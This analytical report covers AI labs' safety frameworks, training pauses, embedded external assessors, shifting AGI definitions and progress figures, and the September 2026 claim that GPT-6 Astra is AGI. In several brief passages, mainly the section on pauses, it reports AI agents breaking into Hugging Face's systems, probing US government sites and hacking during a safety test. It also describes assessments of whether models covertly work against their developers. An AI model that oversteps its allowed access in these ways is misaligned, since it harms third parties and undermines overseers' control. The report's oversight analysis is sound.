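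OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and released Astra on September 3, 27 days after its first warning. On a literal reading, OpenAI followed its rule, because it had specified, tested and implemented the safeguards by the time it found that Astra was Critical. A stricter reading would apply the rule from August 7, the date of the first warning. That month, OpenAI already thought the model might be Critical and was still working out its new requirements, yet it continued some of Astra's development. In 2025, it had treated "cannot rule out" as enough to apply the whole High standard, but the same finding a year later led to a partial halt.

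The framework change that made it easier for OpenAI to release Astra dated from 2025, and the company did not rewrite the framework to allow the release. Under the original 2023 version, OpenAI would have had to grade Astra's remaining cyber risk as "medium" or lower and defend that grade. Under the newer wording, it only had to find its safeguards sufficient. It had also written the standard for those safeguards that same month, so outsiders had no earlier text to compare the safeguards with. OpenAI's president called Astra AGI on the day of its release, but none of these measures depended on that claim.

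### Pauses that no threshold required

During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic also paused training some unreleased models for several weeks that year, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Two incidents prompted the pause, one of them during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

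The causes of OpenAI's summer slowdown are hard to separate because the warning about Astra came only weeks after the break-in. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but that the incident had made them more urgent.

In a clearer case, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models on September 25, after a safety incident. It was the second such halt in three months, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again. The halt didn't extend to new products, and four days later the company released another model with a Critical rating in cybersecurity, according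 to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026).

No cybersecurity threshold could have triggered this pause, because Astra had reached Critical, the framework's highest level, more than three weeks earlier. The thresholds also measure what a model can do, which gives little information about what it will do without being asked or whether the barriers around it will hold. An incident can expose both. OpenAI seems to have recognised this gap before September. In its August statement, it said it needed a broader approach than the current framework and planned to revise the framework to cover training as well as release.

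Incidents are useful as triggers because people can see that something has gone wrong without agreeing on a definition of AGI, or even of "Critical". Otherwise they are poor triggers, because they work only after a failure, and only if somebody notices it. They also don't specify what must change before work resumes, so OpenAI's condition for restarting was its own confidence. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who now works on AI standards, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step but that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions".

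Even so, a pause is stronger evidence of concern than an announcement, because a company gives something up by pausing. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI later said it had paused in September "at a real competitive cost". Both companies also had other reasons to appear cautious, since they were preparing to sell shares to the public and faced pressure from lawmakers. Nolan suggests that they were competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing down enough to lose customers.

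On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's most recent delay, which did not follow an incident. Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that six weeks is a substantial sacrifice because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

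Anthropic paused nine months after dropping its commitment to pause. This supports its defenders' view that the company didn't need a binding rule to act responsibly, but it doesn't replace the information the rule gave outsiders. Amodei said that Anthropic had required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". Outsiders would need to know what that standard was to predict the next delay or check whether this one had lasted long enough.

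### Outside checks

Governments had little formal power over Astra's release. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that the US government had reviewed the model and asked for no changes. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the review is voluntary and that the government expressly disclaims any role in clearing models for release. The European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. Testing can still matter without a veto. The British institute's test of an Anthropic model had no legal force, but what happened during it contributed to a pause of several weeks.

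Most outside testing used to happen shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that much of the risk depends on a company's procedures and monitors, which testers can't examine by questioning a finished model.

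After Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the access an employee has, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on September 12 that OpenAI would also give them "employee-like access". Ten days later, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported the principles that OpenAI wanted assessors to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before publishing their findings. Such a delay is normal for software flaws, where early publication helps attackers. It is harder to justify when assessors find that a company has misjudged a threshold, because the public may need to know before the company fixes the problem.

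On November 16, OpenAI named four organisations as its first embedded assessors:

| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, for six people over four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, with its test and monitoring records |
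| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts, for six weeks |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to find faults in training | Models' internal activity |

Under the publication rules, Apollo may publish two reports. OpenAI can remove confidential information from them, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that staff had switched off a monitor for a week, and OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could publish only that it had asked OpenAI to confirm a statement and that OpenAI had declined, unless Apollo had its own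 records.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar terms, and Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. Its staff will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about such models, which is a serious limit because dangerous behaviour can appear long before release. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body above OpenAI's management will see them. Goodfire's work differs a little because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work.

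Critics compared the programme with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. By agreement with OpenAI, it intends to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027.

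By early December, one of the assessors, Apollo, was also complaining. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo's ability to complain publicly during the pilot counts in the programme's favour. Mowshowitz takes much the same view of the whole arrangement. He welcomes it because OpenAI did it voluntarily, but insists that it falls short of what Altman promised.

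OpenAI's initial assessments cover alignment and safeguards. None of the four organisations is assigned to check capability ratings, so OpenAI still decides whether its next model counts as High or Critical.

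## Developers' own definitions, dates and progress figures, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI and its competitors also write their own definitions of AGI, predict when they will build it, and publish figures on their progress. Some of the predicted dates have now arrived, so outsiders can start to check those predictions.

### What the company leaders expected

Sam Altman of OpenAI has changed terms most often. In February 2023, in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans" and gave no date. In September 2024, in *The Intelligence Age*, he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Counting from then, 2,000 days would end in March 2030 and 3,000 in December 2032. By January 2025 he was confident that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. A month later, in *Three Observations*, he called AGI a weakly defined term for a system that can tackle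 increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. In August 2025 he told CNBC it was "not a super useful term". In December 2025 he proposed defining superintelligence instead, as a system that could run a country, a major company or a large laboratory better than any person, even a person assisted by AI.

In late August 2026, Altman used the term AGI again, saying that OpenAI had not quite reached it but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* ("OpenAI says it will achieve AGI by year-end").

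Dario Amodei of Anthropic has mostly avoided the term AGI. In August 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a model that seemed like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation could be two or three years away. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* used "powerful AI" instead. The essay defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use whatever a person working at a computer can use, can work alone on tasks that take weeks, and can run as millions of copies. Amodei thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI might be only one to two years from autonomously building its next generation.

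Over three years, he has moved his predicted dates only slightly later, but he now expects a far more capable system, one that can work at the level of a Nobel Prize winner rather than one that can hold a good conversation.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind defines AGI as a system that matches all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, without the gaps of today's systems. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that there was about a 50% chance of such a system by 2030. One test he suggests is whether a system that knew only the physics of about 1900 could come up with relativity.

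Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most of these systems run on, said in March 2024 that AI would pass every human test within five years. TMTPost reports that by September 2026 he had told investors that AGI had arrived "for many tasks", which is a weaker claim than general intelligence, and had then called the milestone meaningless.

### An intern by September 2026

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI set two dated goals that didn't mention AGI. Sam Altman promised an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). The Information reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave March 2028 as the date for systems that could do more advanced research.

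OpenAI declared the intern goal met on September 6, 2026. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", some of which would take an experienced researcher several days.

Some accounts from the previous spring had described a more independent intern. S5 Labs' *OpenAI's Path to Autonomous AI Researchers* (2026) described one that could tackle specific research problems from start to finish, and AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern* mentioned an expectation of small scientific discoveries. These accounts are weak evidence that OpenAI lowered its standard, because both are secondhand and "intern-level" never implied much independence. But the 2025 announcement, as reported, also had no pass mark, so nobody can rule out that OpenAI lowered it.

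Much of OpenAI's evidence concerns how heavily its staff use AI agents. By mid-August the agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that runs all day and fails still adds a full day to the total.

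The success rates are more relevant. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed real tasks. Among tasks whose outcome it could establish, the success rate generally rose between January and July. However, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and those tasks are shorter than the few-day tasks in the definition.

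OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, and human interns need help too. OpenAI therefore probably met the goal as it was worded in September, but probably did not if an intern has to work alone. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI graded its own work using its own definition and measurements.

In July, Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks, which suggests a better test. OpenAI could take 100 tasks that it gave to real interns, give them to the system with the same amount of supervision, and ask outside researchers to compare the results without knowing who or what produced them. The system would pass if they found its work at least as good in half the cases.

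The 2028 goal needs to be defined this precisely soon. Bellan's report describes a "fully automated" researcher, whereas OpenAI now describes one that works "under human supervision". Under the second description, people could still choose every question and decide which results to pursue, as OpenAI says they do today. A forecaster would need to know how much supervision is allowed, who chooses the research questions and who judges the answers. One possible criterion is that, by the end of March 2028, the system has planned and carried out ten projects that outside reviewers have rated as highly as ten by OpenAI's own teams with the same computing budget.

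### Powerful AI by early 2027

Anthropic's window is still open. If "early 2027" ends in March, the company has almost four months left.

Amodei's definition of powerful AI is detailed enough to score one part at a time. AI has already proved theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove, which was one of his examples in 2024. It does less well on breadth and independence. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI tried Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work. None of them met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That standard is presumably lower than the Nobel Prize winner's level in Amodei's definition, so the publicly available models don't yet seem to qualify as powerful AI.

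An unreleased model might qualify, so resolution criteria should specify whether the model has to be available to outsiders by the deadline or only has to exist. If existence is enough, the question can't be settled until someone independent has tested what Anthropic had in March.

A missed prediction would also be weaker evidence about Anthropic's judgment than it might seem, because "expect" doesn't specify a probability. If the company thought powerful AI had a 60% chance of arriving in time, it should expect to be wrong in 40% of such cases.

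### 80% of the way to AGI

Two OpenAI executives have said that the company is 80% of the way to AGI. Greg Brockman, its president, said so in early May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. According to The Verge's post *Brockman says we are 80 percent of the way to AGI*, he explained that the models were smart and capable but "not fully connected to the world". In late August Mark Chen, the chief research officer, gave the same figure, TMTPost reports.

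The two men's figures were probably not measurements. If both men had been measuring the same thing, their figures would mean that OpenAI made no progress in almost four months, even though it launched GPT-5.6 and was developing Astra in that time.

The 80% remark can't be scored without a unit. If it referred to time since OpenAI's founding, which was about 10.4 years in May, AGI would arrive at the end of 2028, two years later than Altman's forecast. If it referred to a score like the one in *A Definition of AGI*, on which GPT-5 got 57%, anyone could check it by testing the model. It could also refer to the share of paid work that the system does better than people, as in OpenAI's Charter. TMTPost proposes a test along those lines, under which OpenAI should be able to point to an internal system by the end of 2026 that clearly outperforms people on a broad, independently sampled set of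 economically valuable tasks. Otherwise, TMTPost would treat the 80% as marketing.

Altman's forecast of an internal system he would *call* AGI by the end of the year has a clear deadline, but only Altman can decide whether it came true.

### Progress figures from inside the companies

Anthropic has published a percentage with a clearer meaning, the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported that this share was 26% in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the figure alongside measures of how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

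Anthropic's own models produce the ratings and could overstate how much of the work Claude leads. If the rating model had wrongly labeled 5% of the work that people led as led by Claude, the reported figure would have been about 5% even when Claude led nothing. The February figure was less than 1%, so such mistakes must have been rare, at least then. By August, people and Claude probably shared more of the work, which would have left the rating model with more borderline cases to classify.

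The figure also depends on how the work is counted. If the 26 of 100 projects that Claude leads are the shorter ones, they might account for only a tenth of the research effort.

Extrapolating the figure is even riskier, because the result depends on the assumed growth pattern. The share rose from 1% in February to 26% in August. Linear growth would bring it to 50% in February 2027, while exponential growth would do so within about five weeks of the August measurement. The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and expected Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

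### From feeling faster to being faster

Staff surveys are another common source of figures. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. That doesn't mean the company develops better models 12 times faster, because an experiment that takes an hour to set up instead of a day may still have to wait a week for computing time.

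Estimates differ on how much faster staff must work to double overall progress. Earlier in 2026, when staff reported working about four times faster, Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times that gain, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of fivefold for researchers. A true 12-fold gain would be less than a third of Anthropic's figure but more than double Redwood's.

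The surveys have been poor. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also recommended a larger sample and more detailed response options. It would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

METR then examined Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, computing use and staffing from August 12 to October 29, and interviewed about 15 employees. The main evidence it could publish was a composite of many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

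METR's overall judgment that progress had roughly doubled also rested on evidence that readers can't see. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed that this made the work harder to check, but said the redacted details could help other laboratories go faster.

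The assessment revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report in August, the company described the acceleration as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, its central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

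The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but Anthropic's 2025 safety policy used a doubling as the mark of "dramatic acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public wording wasn't false, but it left out the uncertainty that would have mattered most to anyone watching the threshold.

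### How much weight to give a figure nobody can reproduce

A forecaster shouldn't ignore such figures, but they may be weak evidence. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that AI has doubled a company's rate of progress. She also thinks there is a 90% chance that the company will publish an impressive number if it has, and a 60% chance if it hasn't. Seeing the number should raise her estimate only from 50% to 60%. If outside assessors would confirm a real doubling 80% of the time and wrongly confirm a false one 20% of the time, their confirmation alone would raise it from 50% to 80%.

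Changes over time are usually more informative than levels, as long as the company keeps its method the same. A rater that always gives Claude too much credit can still detect a rapid rise.

Figures that embarrass the company also deserve more weight. OpenAI later disclosed that when it restricted work on Astra in August, the computing used to train models of that class by trial and error fell by 59.2% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing. The 85% figure made the restriction look like a much smaller sacrifice, and OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to publish it.

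### Do definitions follow business needs?

TMTPost argues that saying AGI is near is a way to raise money. AGI-level systems need expensive computing power, and investors fund whichever company looks closest to the milestone. Each laboratory therefore has a reason to choose the definition that makes its own progress look fastest.

The main shifts do coincide with business events:

| Date | What the company said | Business setting | Likely gain |
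|---|---|---|---|
| January–February 2025 | OpenAI knows how to build AGI, a "weakly defined" term | Plans to restructure and raise money; Microsoft contract still tied to AGI | Confidence attracts investors; vagueness avoids a contract dispute |
| March 2025 | Anthropic expects powerful AI by early 2027 | New funding at a $61.5 billion valuation | An early date attracts investors and gets policymakers' attention |
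| October 2025 | OpenAI sets dated goals for AI researchers | Restructuring completed the same day; $1.4 trillion computing plan | The goals help justify the spending without any claim about AGI |
| June 2026 | Anthropic publishes evidence that AI speeds up its research | Draft papers filed for a stock market listing | Mixed: it advertises the product but invites regulation |
| August 2026 | OpenAI is "80%" of the way, with internal AGI due by year-end | Hopes of a listing at nearly $1 trillion; Anthropic ahead in coding tools | An early date helps OpenAI look like the leader |

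The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* describes OpenAI's April 2026 principles partly as a justification for business decisions, such as buying enormous amounts of computing power on relatively modest revenue. The principle of adaptability also lets OpenAI change course later.

The coincidences are weaker evidence than they look, because these companies are nearly always raising money, negotiating or preparing to go public, so a statement made in almost any month would have fallen close to some deal. The commercial explanation is also too flexible if it can account for both early dates, which please investors, and late ones, which calm regulators. Testing it requires saying in advance whether a company's interests favour early or late dates.

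Until October 2025, OpenAI's board could still declare AGI and cut off some of Microsoft's rights, so talking up AGI would have strengthened OpenAI's position in the negotiations. But during those negotiations Altman called AGI "not a super useful" term, which doesn't fit the simple explanation that OpenAI defined AGI to suit the contract. The contract did make him careful. In a footnote to *Three Observations*, he wrote that his use of "AGI" wasn't meant to alter or interpret the definitions in the Microsoft agreement.

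After April 2026, when OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on AGI, its executives described AGI as close or nearly complete. This fits the commercial explanation, since such claims now had fewer legal consequences, but it fits equally well with OpenAI having built a much stronger model. The company also wasn't obviously desperate for attention. Willison (2026) quotes a Financial Times report that OpenAI's revenue had risen 35% in the quarter to date, after a sluggish start to the year.

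Developers may also have changed their language because the systems surprised them. People with nothing to sell were surprised too. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected AI to speed up Anthropic's research so much, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. When a system meets some definitions of AGI but not others, it may be sensible to replace the term with a narrower one, such as "automated research intern".

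Some of the disagreement is clearly sincere rather than financial. Hassabis's standard is harder to meet than OpenAI's, which is an understandable choice for a neuroscientist, although Google's advertising income also gives him less need to impress investors. Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher, calls AGI a hype term and would test whether AI can do any intellectual job a person could be hired for. Yann LeCun, another leading researcher, argues that large language models can't lead to AGI.

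Private documents would help to distinguish between these explanations. If a company used one definition for its own planning and an easier one for investors, the commercial explanation would be hard to reject. Anthropic's two risk reports are the closest available evidence, and they use the same definition with different emphasis. A company that changed its definition because it learned something should also be willing to report its systems' results on both the old and new definitions. OpenAI hasn't published a score for any model against the Charter's standard of "most economically valuable work".

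On present evidence, business needs affect when companies speak about AGI and which figures they emphasise, but there is much less evidence that those needs change what the companies' leaders think AGI is. The clearest case of a definition written for commercial reasons is the reported $100 billion profit test, which came from a contract negotiation.

The planned stock market listings offer another test, because securities law penalizes false statements to investors. If OpenAI's prospectus repeats the claim that the company is 80% of the way to AGI, its lawyers will presumably want to know what that percentage measures.

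## The claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, September 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company was 80% of the way to AGI. On September 3, when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, he said he thought the company had reached AGI.

### Who said what

Brockman ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Earlier in the briefing, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and suggested that people might one day date its creation to about that time, perhaps to Astra. He gave this as a personal belief and left users to decide whether Astra qualified, as Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

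Brockman had been vaguer in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that the model to cross most people's threshold for AGI might be Astra, its predecessor or its successor.

OpenAI did not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as the world's most intelligent but never as AGI, and Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, notes that OpenAI wasn't officially using the label. Some coverage suggested otherwise. For example, Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, attributed to OpenAI the view that Astra probably marked the onset of AGI.

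Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in late August that the company was not quite at AGI. He called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on the *Sources* podcast (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026), in an episode that Sources' *Trailer* announced for September 1. But he also told customers at a preview that he expected Astra to invent new things that mattered, which he called "a very AGI-like thing" (Axios, 2026). Since Altman and Brockman gave different answers within about two weeks, neither man's remarks can be taken as the company's position.

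The bluntest statement came from Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who wrote on X on September 6 that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia sold the chips used to train Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang had said much the same in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about AI that could build a technology company worth $1 billion. He told Fridman, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever" (Fortune, 2026). In September he gave no definition. Also on September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay that called for extreme caution and predicted that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

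### What Astra did on ARC-AGI-3

The most widely quoted evidence was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games played without instructions. ARC Prize ran the model with two harnesses. In the standard one, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to condense long histories.

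| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Keeping the reasoning made much more difference than the effort setting. It also cost less, at $18,817 for the 99.9% run compared with $26,098 for the 62.7% run. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, so even the cheaper run cost as much as roughly 1,470 human attempts.

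OpenAI's results table put Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

Either score can be the relevant one. Any developer can use the features behind the 99.9%, so that score reflects a system customers could build. But ARC Prize says a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and Astra fell well short of that. A harness can also greatly improve a weaker model's results. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, but it cleared every level of the public games with a harness that Nvidia built.

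Astra was efficient as well as successful. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public for comparison. At maximum effort, with the harness that keeps its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Astra's efficiency seems to come partly from its notes, in which it reduced each game to a few symbolic rules and used them to plan its moves.

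ARC Prize still didn't call Astra AGI, because games with fixed rules and goals require only a few of the skills people can learn. Mike Knoop, the foundation's co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Bauschard (2026) writes in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that Knoop sees invention as the main remaining gap and plans to make it the subject of ARC-AGI-4.

The foundation's description of Astra as "meaningful progress" is consistent with what the benchmark's creator, François Chollet, said when it came out in March. Semafor reported him as saying that a rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI. Semafor itself went further, saying that the test would warn when true AGI arrived.

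### Astra against the definitions

A week after the launch, AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. It noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. It found evidence on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but nobody had directly tested Astra on others.

Much of that evidence comes from OpenAI. According to The Next Web, Fortune compared archived copies of the launch announcement and found five altered figures. Astra's reported rate on an internal hallucination test changed from 4.2% to 2% and soon back to 4.2%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that OpenAI's documentation for that test didn't give the number of questions.

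To meet the Charter's definition of AGI, Astra would have to be "highly autonomous" and do better than people at most work that has economic value. The relevant results are for computer work. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary software, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, up from 18.1% for Sol. The table includes no human scores, so it can't show whether Astra outperforms people. The AutomationBench score also suggests that somebody would have to check and finish much of the work, which is hard to reconcile with "highly autonomous".

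The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra fell about 80 Elo points on a benchmark weighted by economic value. Under the usual formula for Elo, the rating system used in chess, a player 80 points behind loses about 61% of the time. None of these tests covers physical work. On the public evidence, Astra doesn't meet the Charter's definition, even if one counts only office tasks.

The claim is easier to support under Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which classed ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI" in 2023. Astra surely reaches at least that level. The next level, Competent, requires matching the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, would put it far above Competent in that one field. But nobody has given Astra and a group of skilled adults the same broad set of tasks. The ARC-AGI-3 trials can't provide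 this comparison, because ARC Prize didn't select the human participants for skill at puzzles. It is plausible but unproven that Astra is Competent AGI.

Astra had no official score on the ten-domain scale of *A Definition of AGI*, and its score would depend heavily on how graders treated its memory. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, Astra can keep notes over a long job and search its earlier work. If graders rejected this as a workaround, as the paper's reasoning suggests, and gave it 0 for storing new memories, its total score could not exceed 90%. Brockman disagrees with that reasoning and told Stratechery that whether memory is stored in the model's weights or in a scratchpad is a detail. Astra also invents facts, which counts against a model in the memory-retrieval domain. Its hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test was still 51%, down from Sol's 92%.

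AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must produce something its designers can't explain from how they built it. OpenAI's launch results don't include a robot making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, a university degree or a set of vocational exams. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra drafts a tax return from a wage statement, but Nilsson's employment test would require an exam for each of many occupations.

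That leaves the ten tasks in Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage's bet, which Marcus cited in his reply to Huang. Astra came close on at least two:

- Learning new video games: ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence, but its games are simple and turn-based, and the bet refers to "almost any" new game.
- Converting proofs into a form that a computer can check: Astra did this for a proof of a famous open problem within days of its release. The bet suggests 20 papers out of 20.

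Marcus and Brundage's bet requires an AI to succeed at eight of ten tasks, including following a film, discussing a new novel and writing an obituary. OpenAI's announcement reports no test of these three, and the judges need not rule until after the end of 2027. Nearly every adult would fall short of the eight-task threshold, since Marcus and Brundage themselves say that four of the tasks push the limits of the most proficient people.

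### The case for and the case against

Brockman's claim is most persuasive to someone who agrees with Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google that language models were already general in 2023, and asks only whether they are now good enough. Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people who finished them, did mathematics that very few people can do, and operated the software that office workers use. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize called it a "meaningful step change" in solving new environments and in learning efficiency. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI said, "end of one era, start of another." OpenAI picked both remarks for its announcement, but neither man works for the company.

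The consultancy Forrester reached the same verdict using criteria it had published 13 months earlier, so it can't have fitted them to Astra. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* credits the model with building its own tools and learning within a session, and calls collaboration its weakest point. However, the first of Forrester's four stages of AGI requires only a system that works "within a specific domain under close supervision". That is a useful description of Astra, but it hardly sounds like general intelligence.

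The critics mostly accepted that Astra was a real advance. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, was delighted that it built symbolic models of its surroundings, an approach he had promoted for nearly a decade. But he wrote that nobody knew how robust the ability was, and he expected many failures on open-ended tasks in the real world. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. In *Neues ChatGPT-Modell vorgestellt* ("New ChatGPT model presented"), the German researchers Lauscher, Holz and colleagues (2026) said that Astra seemed powerful but that OpenAI had published too little for outsiders to judge it.

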